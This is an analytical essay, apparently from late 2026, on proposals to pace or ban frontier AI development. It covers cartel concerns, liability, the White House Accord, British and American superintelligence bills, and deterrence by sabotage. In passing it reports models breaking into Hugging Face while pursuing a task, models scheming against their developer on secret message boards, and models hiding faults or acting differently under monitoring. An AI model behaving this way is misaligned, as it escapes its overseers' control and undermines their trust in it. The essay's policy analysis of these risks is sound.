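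In the earlier example, the risk of extinction starts at 10% and safety research halves it every three years. Two months of delay would cut the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, a year by about 2 and ten years by about 9. The general pattern is the same for any steady rate of progress. A short slowdown is worth having, but it leaves most of the danger in place.

Miotti's objection is therefore strong against a waiting period with nothing planned after it, but weaker against a slowdown whose supporters have a plan for its end. Larsen and Dean want their year to lead to Plan A or to the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Amodei's checkpoints could in principle hold a model back until its developer could show that it was safe, though that depends on how demanding the tests are.

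### Would pacing create a cartel?

David Sacks and Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, object that pacing would let the leading firms form a cartel. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that compliance is expensive, so rules that Anthropic can afford might ruin a start-up. Open models, perhaps the biggest long-term threat to Anthropic's business, could suffer too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race while preparing to go public.

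In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but if competitors simply agree to produce less, the agreement is illegal whatever their reasons. Holland & Knight warns that a safety argument is unlikely to protect companies if a court sees their deal that way. A promise to slow down together is therefore much riskier than a joint safety project in which each company sets its own timetable. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. A pause faces the same problem, which *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised after Anthropic's call in June for a coordinated way to stop.

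That is why Amodei asked for government mediation or a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for a waiver a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

The "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that a group of state lawmakers called for in September relies most heavily on cooperation between companies. The companies could agree on it faster than Congress could pass a law, but it is also the version most open to the cartel objection, because competitors would decide how much to slow each other down. Someone would also have to judge when safety had overtaken the race for capability and the framework could end, and the companies would have an obvious interest in that decision.

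Amodei says he prefers a law covering every American frontier company, which would not require competitors to reach an agreement. He wants voluntary standards in the meantime because "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's waiting period support Sacks's point that companies can slow down without anyone's permission, but only briefly, as no company has accepted a delay of as much as a year.

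Larsen and Dean's scheme would shift compute from research to customers, pushing companies to sell more, whereas an ordinary cartel raises prices by selling less. Competition for customers might increase, but customers would lose by getting better models later. Rules could spare small companies by applying only near the frontier, but a start-up that reached the frontier would then face a leader whose position the slowdown had helped to protect.

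The cartel objection is strongest against the evaluators. The American Conservative reports that METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. None of this shows that the evaluators are biased. But bank supervisors work for the government, so a company that chooses and pays its own evaluators has only partly copied bank supervision. Congress could fix this by having a public agency appoint the evaluators and charge the companies.

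### Where should the limit be?

Computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in December that nobody knows how to set a cap on progress. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues more broadly that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice. He thinks governments will probably try it anyway once the speed of progress alarms them, and will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

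Ideally, the limit would depend on how dangerous a model is. A company could build and use a model if it made a convincing argument, called a safety case, that the model would not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors disagreed, the company would have to stop until it had addressed their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make such a case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. In Westover's view, auditors would end up relying on their own judgment, under heavy pressure to agree, and companies would carry on with official approval. Westover also thinks that a rule which applies only at the point of danger may slow development too late, because a company's discoveries could be dangerous if stolen, even if the company never built a dangerous model with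 them.

The AI Futures Project therefore prefers a cap on research compute, which auditors can count without first deciding whether a model is safe. The cap's weakness is that nothing in the science of AI makes 15% the right share, and a regulator couldn't easily tell whether 10% or 30% would have been better. Speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary, but officials can adjust them by counting accidents. Regulators couldn't safely do that with AI if the accident they most feared was extinction.

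Regulators could adjust a cap by watching other measures, such as METR's estimates of the pace of AI development, how many decisions monitoring systems block, and whether alignment methods keep working on new models. None of these would show what the right speed is, but regulators could lower the cap when several got worse. The government could similarly lengthen Amodei's waiting period whenever a new model performed badly.

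In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would leave the cap unused until there is a clear need for it. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms. They would have the government decide now at what point automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. Companies that passed that point would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Until then, officials would learn more about what goes on inside the companies and develop better ways to verify an agreement. This approach does little harm if the danger never comes. But if METR is right that progress has already doubled in speed, the government has less time to choose the threshold than it would have had a year ago.

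## Could company safeguards, liability and competition replace a pause?

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, thinks the industry needs neither a pause nor a shared limit on its pace. After Amodei called for pacing in September, Zuckerberg replied on X that each laboratory can slow down by itself when safety requires it, and has good reasons to. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) summarises his argument. He says that people won't use agents that act against their instructions, and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. He adds that any laboratory can hold back its own model, as Meta did with Muse, and that companies can put most of their compute into serving people rather than "racing towards recursive self-improvement".

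If he is right, most obstacles to a pause stop mattering, because nobody would have to find hidden chips, negotiate with China or get round competition law. But his safeguards can replace a pause only if they work before a disaster, not just after one.

### A balance of power

Zuckerberg had set out the theory behind this a month earlier, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks the greatest danger is that a few people, companies or governments, or an AI itself, end up controlling superintelligence. He argues that because people want conflicting things, no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, however carefully it was aligned. He would give everybody a superintelligent agent that pursues its owner's goals, and let the agents check each other as people and businesses do now.

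His main example is a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He thinks hacking would work the same way. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix security flaws.

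The lawyer example is persuasive because a trial has two sides, fixed rules and a judge. Defense is harder in computer security, where defenders have to repair a flaw everywhere and an attacker needs only one place they missed. It is harder still in biology, because one person's agent can't undo a pathogen that another person's agent helped to make. Zuckerberg would control the physical materials, speed up the development of cures, and change his approach "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", but waiting for such examples is reasonable only if the first ones do little harm.

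A critic in the newsletter Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the more basic question is whether people can control these systems at all. His examples all assume that an agent does what its owner wants. If agents had goals of their own, giving one to everybody would spread the problem, and copies of the same model would probably share the same faults. Zuckerberg partly answers this by hoping that several laboratories will build models with different values that can check each other. The summer's break-ins are discouraging because they involved models from three laboratories.

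Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment". He wants governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI and steer companies towards controllable tools.

### Would customers reject a misaligned agent?

Zuckerberg argues that people won't trust an agent with private details and important tasks if it works against them, so companies have to solve alignment before billions of people will adopt agents. He also argues that if billions of people are using agents and scrutinising them, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

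Customers are good at noticing some faults. They will quickly abandon an agent that ignores instructions, and a huge number of users will come across faults too rare for testers to find. Anthropic's monitoring blocks about one in 47,000 of the decisions its own agents make. If a customer's agent made 100 decisions a day and went wrong at that rate, the customer would see a fault about once every 15 months, but a million such customers would together see more than 2,000 a day.

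But adoption only shows that people trust their agents, and people can trust agents that don't deserve it. People use OpenAI's models every day, despite Pachocki's warning about the state of alignment. Customers can't see what a model conceals, and they may not object to an agent that cheats other people on their behalf. The models that broke into Hugging Face were trying very hard to finish the task OpenAI had given them.

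Customers also can't reject a model until a company releases it, and one of the models in that break-in was unreleased. Zuckerberg himself thinks the most dangerous situation is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves, which would leave customers with no influence.

### Could lawsuits make companies careful?

Courts act after harm, but the fear of paying damages can make a company careful beforehand. This works fairly well for ordinary accidents and less well when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay.

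Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and its next model has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so removing the risk is worth up to that much. But a court can't take more than the company has, so the company's own expected loss is $10 billion. If it cared only about money, it would spend at most a tenth of what the risk justifies.

The numbers are invented, but the botnet that Amodei fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, enough to ruin many companies. Liability also gives a weak signal after a near miss, because damages normally reflect the harm that happened, and a break-in that does little damage can still reveal serious danger. Courts or legislators could make companies pay more for such incidents, but someone would have to decide how much worse each one might have been.

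How existing law applies to AI is also unsettled. The government's new Super Intelligence Force is still considering whether and how liability law can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). President Trump announced the group on 4 October. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due around the start of February.

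### Extinction leaves no customers and no courts

The main objection to relying on customers and lawsuits is that neither can punish a company for killing everyone. A company that cared only about money would treat extinction as no worse than bankruptcy, because it would lose everything either way.

The people who run these companies would die too, and so would their families, which is a much stronger incentive than damages. That would probably be enough if each of them believed the decision was theirs alone. But an executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may see little to gain by stopping. Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* makes this point, arguing that every company can think of itself as responsible while the race as a whole is not. It also asks why the companies that gain by moving first should be the ones to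 decide.

A better reply is that disasters usually come with warnings. Misaligned models would cause small harms before large ones, customers and courts would punish companies for those harms, and companies would fix the causes. OpenAI's pauses after the summer's incidents are some evidence for this. But the company had let its July test continue despite warnings, and Platformer reports that OpenAI models had schemed against the company on secret message boards for months. If a company can miss or ignore warnings inside its own systems, its customers are unlikely to do better. A model that gets better at hiding its faults as it becomes more capable will also produce fewer small harms to learn from.

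### The Muse delay

Zuckerberg's most concrete evidence is that Meta delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". Meta didn't ask other laboratories to wait, and he describes the delay as part of its everyday work. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's two-week pauses that a company can hold back on its own, though the account comes from Meta.

It is harder to say how much Meta lost by the delay. Zuckerberg wrote in August that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable", and that any policy delaying American releases by a month could add significant risk to American leadership. If he is right, Meta gave up a lot by delaying for several months, unless it had no lead. He does accept that companies can take longer over safety when America is further ahead, which is close to Amodei's argument for using up a lead.

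Delaying a release can prevent harm to the public, but only if the company finds the fault itself. The company can still use the model internally during the delay, for example to help build the next one. By Zuckerberg's reasoning, a powerful model is most worrying when only its developer can use it, which is the case throughout a delay of several months.

Meta's independent directors now approve the safety criteria for new models and check whether each model meets them before release. That is better than leaving the decision to one person, although Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who disagree with him. He also proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, along with engineers who can help protect critical systems. Officials could then fix weaknesses in those systems before anyone used the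 finished model to attack them, but they would not decide whether training continued.

### Most compute for people

Zuckerberg concedes the central point of the racing argument, writing that once AI can improve itself, any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial compute to that "will inherently fall behind". He proposes that companies build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while using a "significant majority" of it for people's own goals. In September he said that Meta had made this commitment and that others could too.

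Meta's pledge sets no percentage, and the August essay gives outsiders no way to check it. A company could keep a promise of a "majority" by spending 51% of its compute on customers. Larsen and Dean pair their 15% cap with an auditor. Meta's pledge could still mean a big change, since customers get only 19% of the compute in Larsen and Dean's example before the cap applies.

Zuckerberg imagines a self-improving AI that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. If it ran on 5% of the world's compute, it would have more than five times the effective compute of everyone else combined. Even with 1%, it would roughly match them. Reserving 95% of compute for people therefore wouldn't preserve the balance of power unless they got the same improvements.

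A company could share those improvements with its customers, and Zuckerberg would presumably want to. But people would then depend on the self-improving AI to hand over its best work honestly. The balance of power was supposed to keep people safe without their having to trust a single superintelligence.

| Safeguard | What someone has to notice | When it acts | Does it cover a model used only inside the company? |
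|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leave | An agent working against its user | After release | No |
| Lawsuits | Harm, and who caused it | After harm, though fear of lawsuits can act earlier | Only if the model harms outsiders |
| A laboratory delays its own model | A fault that its own staff can find | Before release | Not unless the company also stops using it |
| Government gets unfinished versions | Weaknesses in critical systems | During training | Partly; officials can protect systems but not stop training |
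| Most compute goes to customers | How a company divides its compute | During development | Partly; it limits the resources, not the results |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls:

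- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed

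These controls would apply during training, which is an advantage over relying on customers and lawsuits. The third layer resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, and the fourth resembles the arrangement Zuckerberg had announced at Meta in August. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces.

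But none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training, or a deadline for fixing problems. The auditors report to the company's own directors. No Chinese company signed the accord, which creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

A former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States is more critical of the accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories only "believe" that companies "should" adopt the controls, and a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove that a company broke such a promise. The negotiator also thinks the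 accord does not change the companies' commercial reasons for pushing ahead, and is less detailed than the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

The wording is a little stronger than that suggests. Near the end, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. That sentence could matter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against unfair or deceptive business practices.

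### How could the FTC enforce a broken promise?

If a company falsely tells the public that it has these controls, the FTC could treat the claim as deception. This would be much easier to enforce for some parts of the accord than for others. Regulators could readily check whether a company has an independent auditor and a board committee, but they could argue with the company for years about whether its internal controls were "robust".

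The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts. He has warned that companies might use safety concerns to get rules that keep out competitors, but both he and Trump say the government will enforce existing law strictly.

Enforcement can be very slow. In 2012 Facebook (now Meta) settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and paid no fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement. A large fine may make a company more likely to keep its later promises, but seven years is too long to wait if models improve several times a year.

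The law against deception also punishes companies for misleading people, not for endangering them. A company that openly announced it was dropping one of the four layers would be hard to accuse of deception. Anthropic openly announced that it was dropping its promise to pause. The accord might therefore make companies more honest about their safeguards without making them keep those safeguards when under pressure.

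### Alexandr Wang and the "default path"

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on X that was much more alarmed than Zuckerberg's. Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, which he had found with Claude. Wang argued that AI research is less intellectually demanding than that proof, so AI will probably automate it and then improve itself. He thinks AI is already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field but still lacks specialised know-how, connections to other systems, and experiments.

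AI's success in mathematics could plausibly carry over to AI research, but this isn't certain, because a computer can check a proof, while many ideas in AI research need slow and expensive experiments. In Anthropic's April experiment, Claude did best where success was easy to measure. Still, AI already does much of the work at the leading companies, so Wang's forecast isn't far-fetched.

He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. He calls it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem left is building it safely. He says people shouldn't accept a "handover", in which AI systems take over decisions that people now make for society. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he thinks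 a good outcome is possible but probably requires "the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'".

Wang was less clear about what those actions are. In a second post the next day, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he mentioned the Muse delay, the accord, and Zuckerberg's call for most compute to serve people. Meta had already done or promised all of these, so they hardly depart from the path the industry is on. Wang set no limit on self-improvement and named nobody who would enforce one. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, points out that Wang doesn't say whether Meta's own approach is part of the default path.

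He also does not make clear what he thinks people can still avoid. He wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", but also that "this path is not inevitable". He may mean that superintelligence will come and people can choose how to live with it, or that they can choose not to build it. The first reading fits better with Meta's plan to deliver superintelligence to billions of people.

Some politicians took the essay as a reason to stop, although Wang had not asked for a pause or a ban. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said that this couldn't wait until 2027.

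If people can't control unconstrained self-improvement, as Wang believes, every laboratory has to accept some constraint. If a laboratory that holds back falls behind, as Zuckerberg believes, few will accept a serious constraint alone. Together, these claims support a common limit, which Zuckerberg rejects. He could answer that companies will coordinate when they see signs of danger, since he wrote in August that they should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving AI shows any indication of harmful behaviour. But they would then have to agree on a slowdown quickly, with no agreed test for harmful behaviour and no way to check that the others had complied.

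## Could superintelligence alone be banned or deterred?

A ban on superintelligence alone is meant to provide most of the safety of a pause while giving up much less. People would keep their chatbots and medical software, and companies could keep developing most kinds of AI. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for such a ban in a single sentence. In September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States turned the idea into bills, and both groups found that they had to forbid much more than superintelligence.

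### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. Miotti's group, ControlAI, had drafted it with support from a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the harm it could do to the state, regardless of how intelligent the system is. An AI system counts if it could seriously damage Britain's security because it can overpower, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

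Developing, deploying or operating such a system would be a crime, and so would taking reckless risks of developing one. The draft also covers what it calls precursors:

- **Computing power.** Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers and report to the government on how much each one uses.
- **Dangerous skills.** These are hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, where an AI can do them without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering the training data.
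- **Automated AI research.** Doing this intentionally would be a crime in itself.

Individuals who developed a superintelligence, or automated AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined 10% of its worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is more, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed. Inspectors could test a company's models without letting it watch. The Home Secretary could stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no law. This would be a big change, because the AI Security Institute now evaluates models only if companies volunteer them, according to a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI.

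The ban would not apply to work done wholly abroad. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could in principle move its frontier work to California. The draft therefore requires the government to seek a worldwide ban and to hold a ministerial meeting about it at least twice a year. Sobel admits in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his bill may not produce an international agreement on its own. He wants the government to take up the subject when Britain chairs the G20 next year.

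The bill has little chance of becoming law. Bills from individual MPs rarely do, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. The government said this bill was not the "right approach", though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The bill's first full debate was due on 13 November, but it was unlikely to go much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

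### The American bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September. The bill would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

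It would also temporarily pause advanced AI development. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that this covers models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would revise every year. The threshold is ten times the one in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a model like DeepSeek-R1 would be exempt. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model, or deploy one that had not already been released. After that, companies would need permission to develop such models and approval to release them.

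The bill also bans systems below superintelligence that have "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar also lists AI that develops new AI in place of people.

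People who recklessly broke certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face forced and permanent dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The department could also order a company to disable a dangerous system or take it off the internet (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

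The pause has two weaknesses. Taken literally, a rule against modifying or fine-tuning the largest models would stop alignment researchers from experimenting on them and companies from retraining a model to remove a fault. Unless the bill made an exception for that work, the pause would prevent much of the research it is supposed to make time for. The pause also ends when the department has its staff and its rules, and the president controls both. A president could end it early by hiring quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it for years by leaving posts empty.

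Both versions of the bill are in committee. In September the Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Some people who worry about superintelligence are also unconvinced by the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

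### Where does superintelligence begin?

The American sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That might have covered models already on sale, which can prove famous theorems and write most of a frontier company's code. In the bill as introduced, an AI had to exceed human performance across most domains to count as superintelligence.

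Neither version makes clear which humans to compare an AI with. An AI that beats the average adult at most mental tasks may already exist, since the average adult can't write software or read a contract in Japanese. An AI that beats the best specialist in most fields would be far more capable. A court or the new department would have to choose between these two standards.

The British draft avoids this by leaving intelligence out of its test, but the test is still hard to apply. Nobody can safely check whether an AI could defeat the army. The answer would also depend on how many copies were running and what they had access to, so a model that is legal on one computer could become illegal when run on a million.

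The draft may also cover too much. The botnet that Amodei fears might count as superintelligence if the police couldn't stop it, even if it were no cleverer than people in general. It might not count under the definition in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, another proposal that Sobel has put to Parliament, which requires a system that could also "upend international stability". If one campaign can't settle on a definition in a single year, the legislatures of several countries will find it harder. (Trump's habit of calling all AI "superintelligence" makes the vocabulary worse.)

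A ban on superintelligence also has a timing problem, however well it is worded. Developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and even then they may miss some of its abilities if it behaves differently when it detects monitoring. A law that applied only to superintelligence would therefore take effect only once one existed. The American bill provides for this by requiring the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but that assumes the superintelligence could not prevent its destruction.

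So a ban has to stop developers short of the line by at least the biggest improvement that one new model might bring, plus whatever the tests miss. Neither quantity is well known. If AI is speeding up AI research, as METR concluded from inside Anthropic, the improvements could also get larger from one model to the next. Both bills therefore cover precursors, which regulators can find in models that people still control.

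### How far does this differ from a pause?

Whether superintelligence alone could be banned depends mostly on how strictly governments would enforce the rules on precursors. Useful and dangerous skills tend to improve together in a general model, because one that gets better at finding bugs in a program also gets better at exploiting them. ControlAI's draft would therefore require developers to manage ordinary skills that are likely to carry over to dangerous ones. If a model did become meaningfully better at hacking, a court would presume that its developer had taken a substantial risk. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped, but few executives would want to risk a life sentence. In Britain, the draft might well end the training of better general models without banning it.

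As written, the American bill goes further still. Its ban on systems with the capacity to deceive people could cover most of the models in use today, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie. The department would presumably interpret the ban more narrowly, perhaps to cover only deception that a model starts on its own, and that interpretation would decide most of what the law forbids.

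Automated research is the most important precursor because many people expect it to lead to superintelligence. The British draft would make it a crime to let an AI decide the aims or methods of AI research unless a person approves them before each important stage. Researchers could still use AI to write code for experiments they had designed. At Anthropic, the rule would mainly outlaw the 26% of research and development that Claude leads.

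The draft's definition of dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its rule on automated research has no such wording. A company could try to satisfy that rule by paying someone to approve hundreds of an AI's research plans a day without reading them. A judge might not accept that as approval, but Parliament could easily make the point explicit.

| Activity | British draft | American bill |
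|---|---|---|
| Using existing chatbots | Legal, unless the Home Secretary issues an emergency order | Legal, if the department reads the ban on precursors narrowly |
| Running experiments that people designed, with AI writing the code | Legal | Probably legal |
| Letting AI plan and run research on its successor | A crime, with up to life in prison | Banned, according to its sponsors |
| Training a general model larger than today's best | Legal with precautions, but at serious legal risk | Banned during the pause, then needs approval |
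| Training a specialised medical model | Legal | Legal, unless it could also help to design weapons |

thezvi's defence of the 2025 statement, that on its critics' own forecasts it would barely affect AI development for years, doesn't work for these bills, since the fourth row of the table describes what several companies are doing now. Supporters of the bills can't fairly tell investors that only a hypothetical technology is at risk.

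Unlike the 2025 statement, neither bill sets a test for lifting its ban on superintelligence, so the ban would last until lawmakers repealed it. In this respect, a ban on superintelligence alone is stricter than most proposals for a pause, and more open to the objection that humanity might never get the benefits of superintelligence. A sponsor could answer that legislatures often repeal laws, but the bills would be easier to defend if they named the evidence that would justify a repeal.

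### What would people keep?

Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the ban is "not about AI in general", and he calls AI vital for defence, science and the economy. Casar also hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs. Much of what they want to keep is narrow AI, which does one kind of task and doesn't need broad autonomy.

The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Working out one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million. Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. In medicine, a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women found that radiologists using AI detected at least as many breast cancers as pairs of radiologists working without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. Neither system can plan, and neither has goals outside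 its task. Greatly improving them would not obviously bring anyone closer to superintelligence.

Limits on computing power are a clumsy way to protect narrow systems, though, because narrow systems can be large. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs new proteins, took just over 10^24 operations to train. It would be slightly too big for the treaty by Scher and colleagues, unless the treaty's technical body exempted it, but it would be well within the American bill's limit.

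Narrow AI can also be dangerous. A model that helps design a vaccine may help somebody else design a toxin, and the American bill's ban on systems that assist with biological weapons could cover such a model. The British draft would treat it more leniently, because its rules on weapons apply only when the AI works without meaningful human direction. The British approach makes sense for the risk of losing control, since a tool that only responds to a biologist will not take over a country. The American rule addresses misuse, which a ban on superintelligence would not prevent.

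It is uncertain how well narrow AI could replace superintelligence. Predicting protein shapes has not cured any major disease by itself, because most of the time in medical research goes into finding the causes of illness and running trials in people. A general AI scientist might help find causes, and today's general models already do some of that work. Keeping those models and adding better specialised ones might provide a large share of the medical benefit. Bostrom's case for hurrying depends on the more ambitious goal of stopping ageing. If that requires superintelligence, a permanent ban would rule it out, and the people who would otherwise have lived much longer would bear most of the loss.

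### Threatening to stop a rival

A national ban doesn't bind other countries. Miotti proposes agreements between pairs of countries rather than a global regulator. The West could verify these agreements through its control over chips and back them with "credible deterrence". Others would rely on deterrence even without an agreement.

Alexandr Wang did not say in his November essay who would enforce a limit on self-improvement, but in 2025 he had argued that rival governments would. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argues that a state that saw its rival getting close to superintelligence would expect either to be dominated or to suffer when the rival lost control of it. The state would therefore disable the project first, if it could. Data centres are easy to damage, so each side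 would know that a bid for dominance was likely to fail. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that deterrence is already more or less in force. States could spy on each other's projects, then sabotage them covertly, and attack data centres openly only as a last resort. Governments could make deterrence safer by announcing in advance what they would respond to and how, and by building large data centres away from cities.

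The great advantage of deterrence is that it doesn't need trust. Even a government that would break any agreement in order to win may hold back if it expects to lose its data centres. The simplified race by Roussel and colleagues can be extended to show how strong the threat must be. In that example, a state that gives a catastrophe no extra weight gains 0.35 by breaking a mutual pause (0.85 instead of 0.5). Now suppose its rival detects and disables the secret project with probability d, which puts the two states back where they started but costs the cheat K in damage. Cheating pays only if

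(1 − d) × 0.35 > d × K

If K is 0.1, a tenth of what winning is worth, the rival needs more than a 78% chance of catching the cheat. If K is 1, a 26% chance is enough. A government with poor intelligence can therefore deter its rival, but only by threatening something much worse than the loss of a training run.

### Detection, thresholds and escalation

A secret superintelligence project would probably be hard to detect, because satellites can't show what a data centre is computing. In the Cold War, Western governments greatly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme until defectors described it, even though it employed tens of thousands of people. An AI project that used AI to do its research would need far fewer people, so it would leave fewer of the traces that spies look for, such as recruitment and travel.

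Deterrence also has the same definition problem as a ban, and mistakes would have worse consequences. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but there is no clear point at which AI research becomes a bid for dominance. If the threshold were AI leading a quarter of a company's research, Anthropic would already have crossed it. If it were much higher, a rival might wait until it was too late for sabotage. Keeping the threshold vague might make everyone more cautious, but it could also lead a government to attack a project that its owner thought was permissible.

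By the arithmetic above, a state with worse intelligence has to make harsher threats, and a harsher response is more likely to start a war between nuclear powers. Even covert sabotage, which looks safer, could lead the victim to blame the wrong country. It also tends to delay a programme without ending it. After the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges in 2010, Iran replaced the damaged machines and went on enriching uranium.

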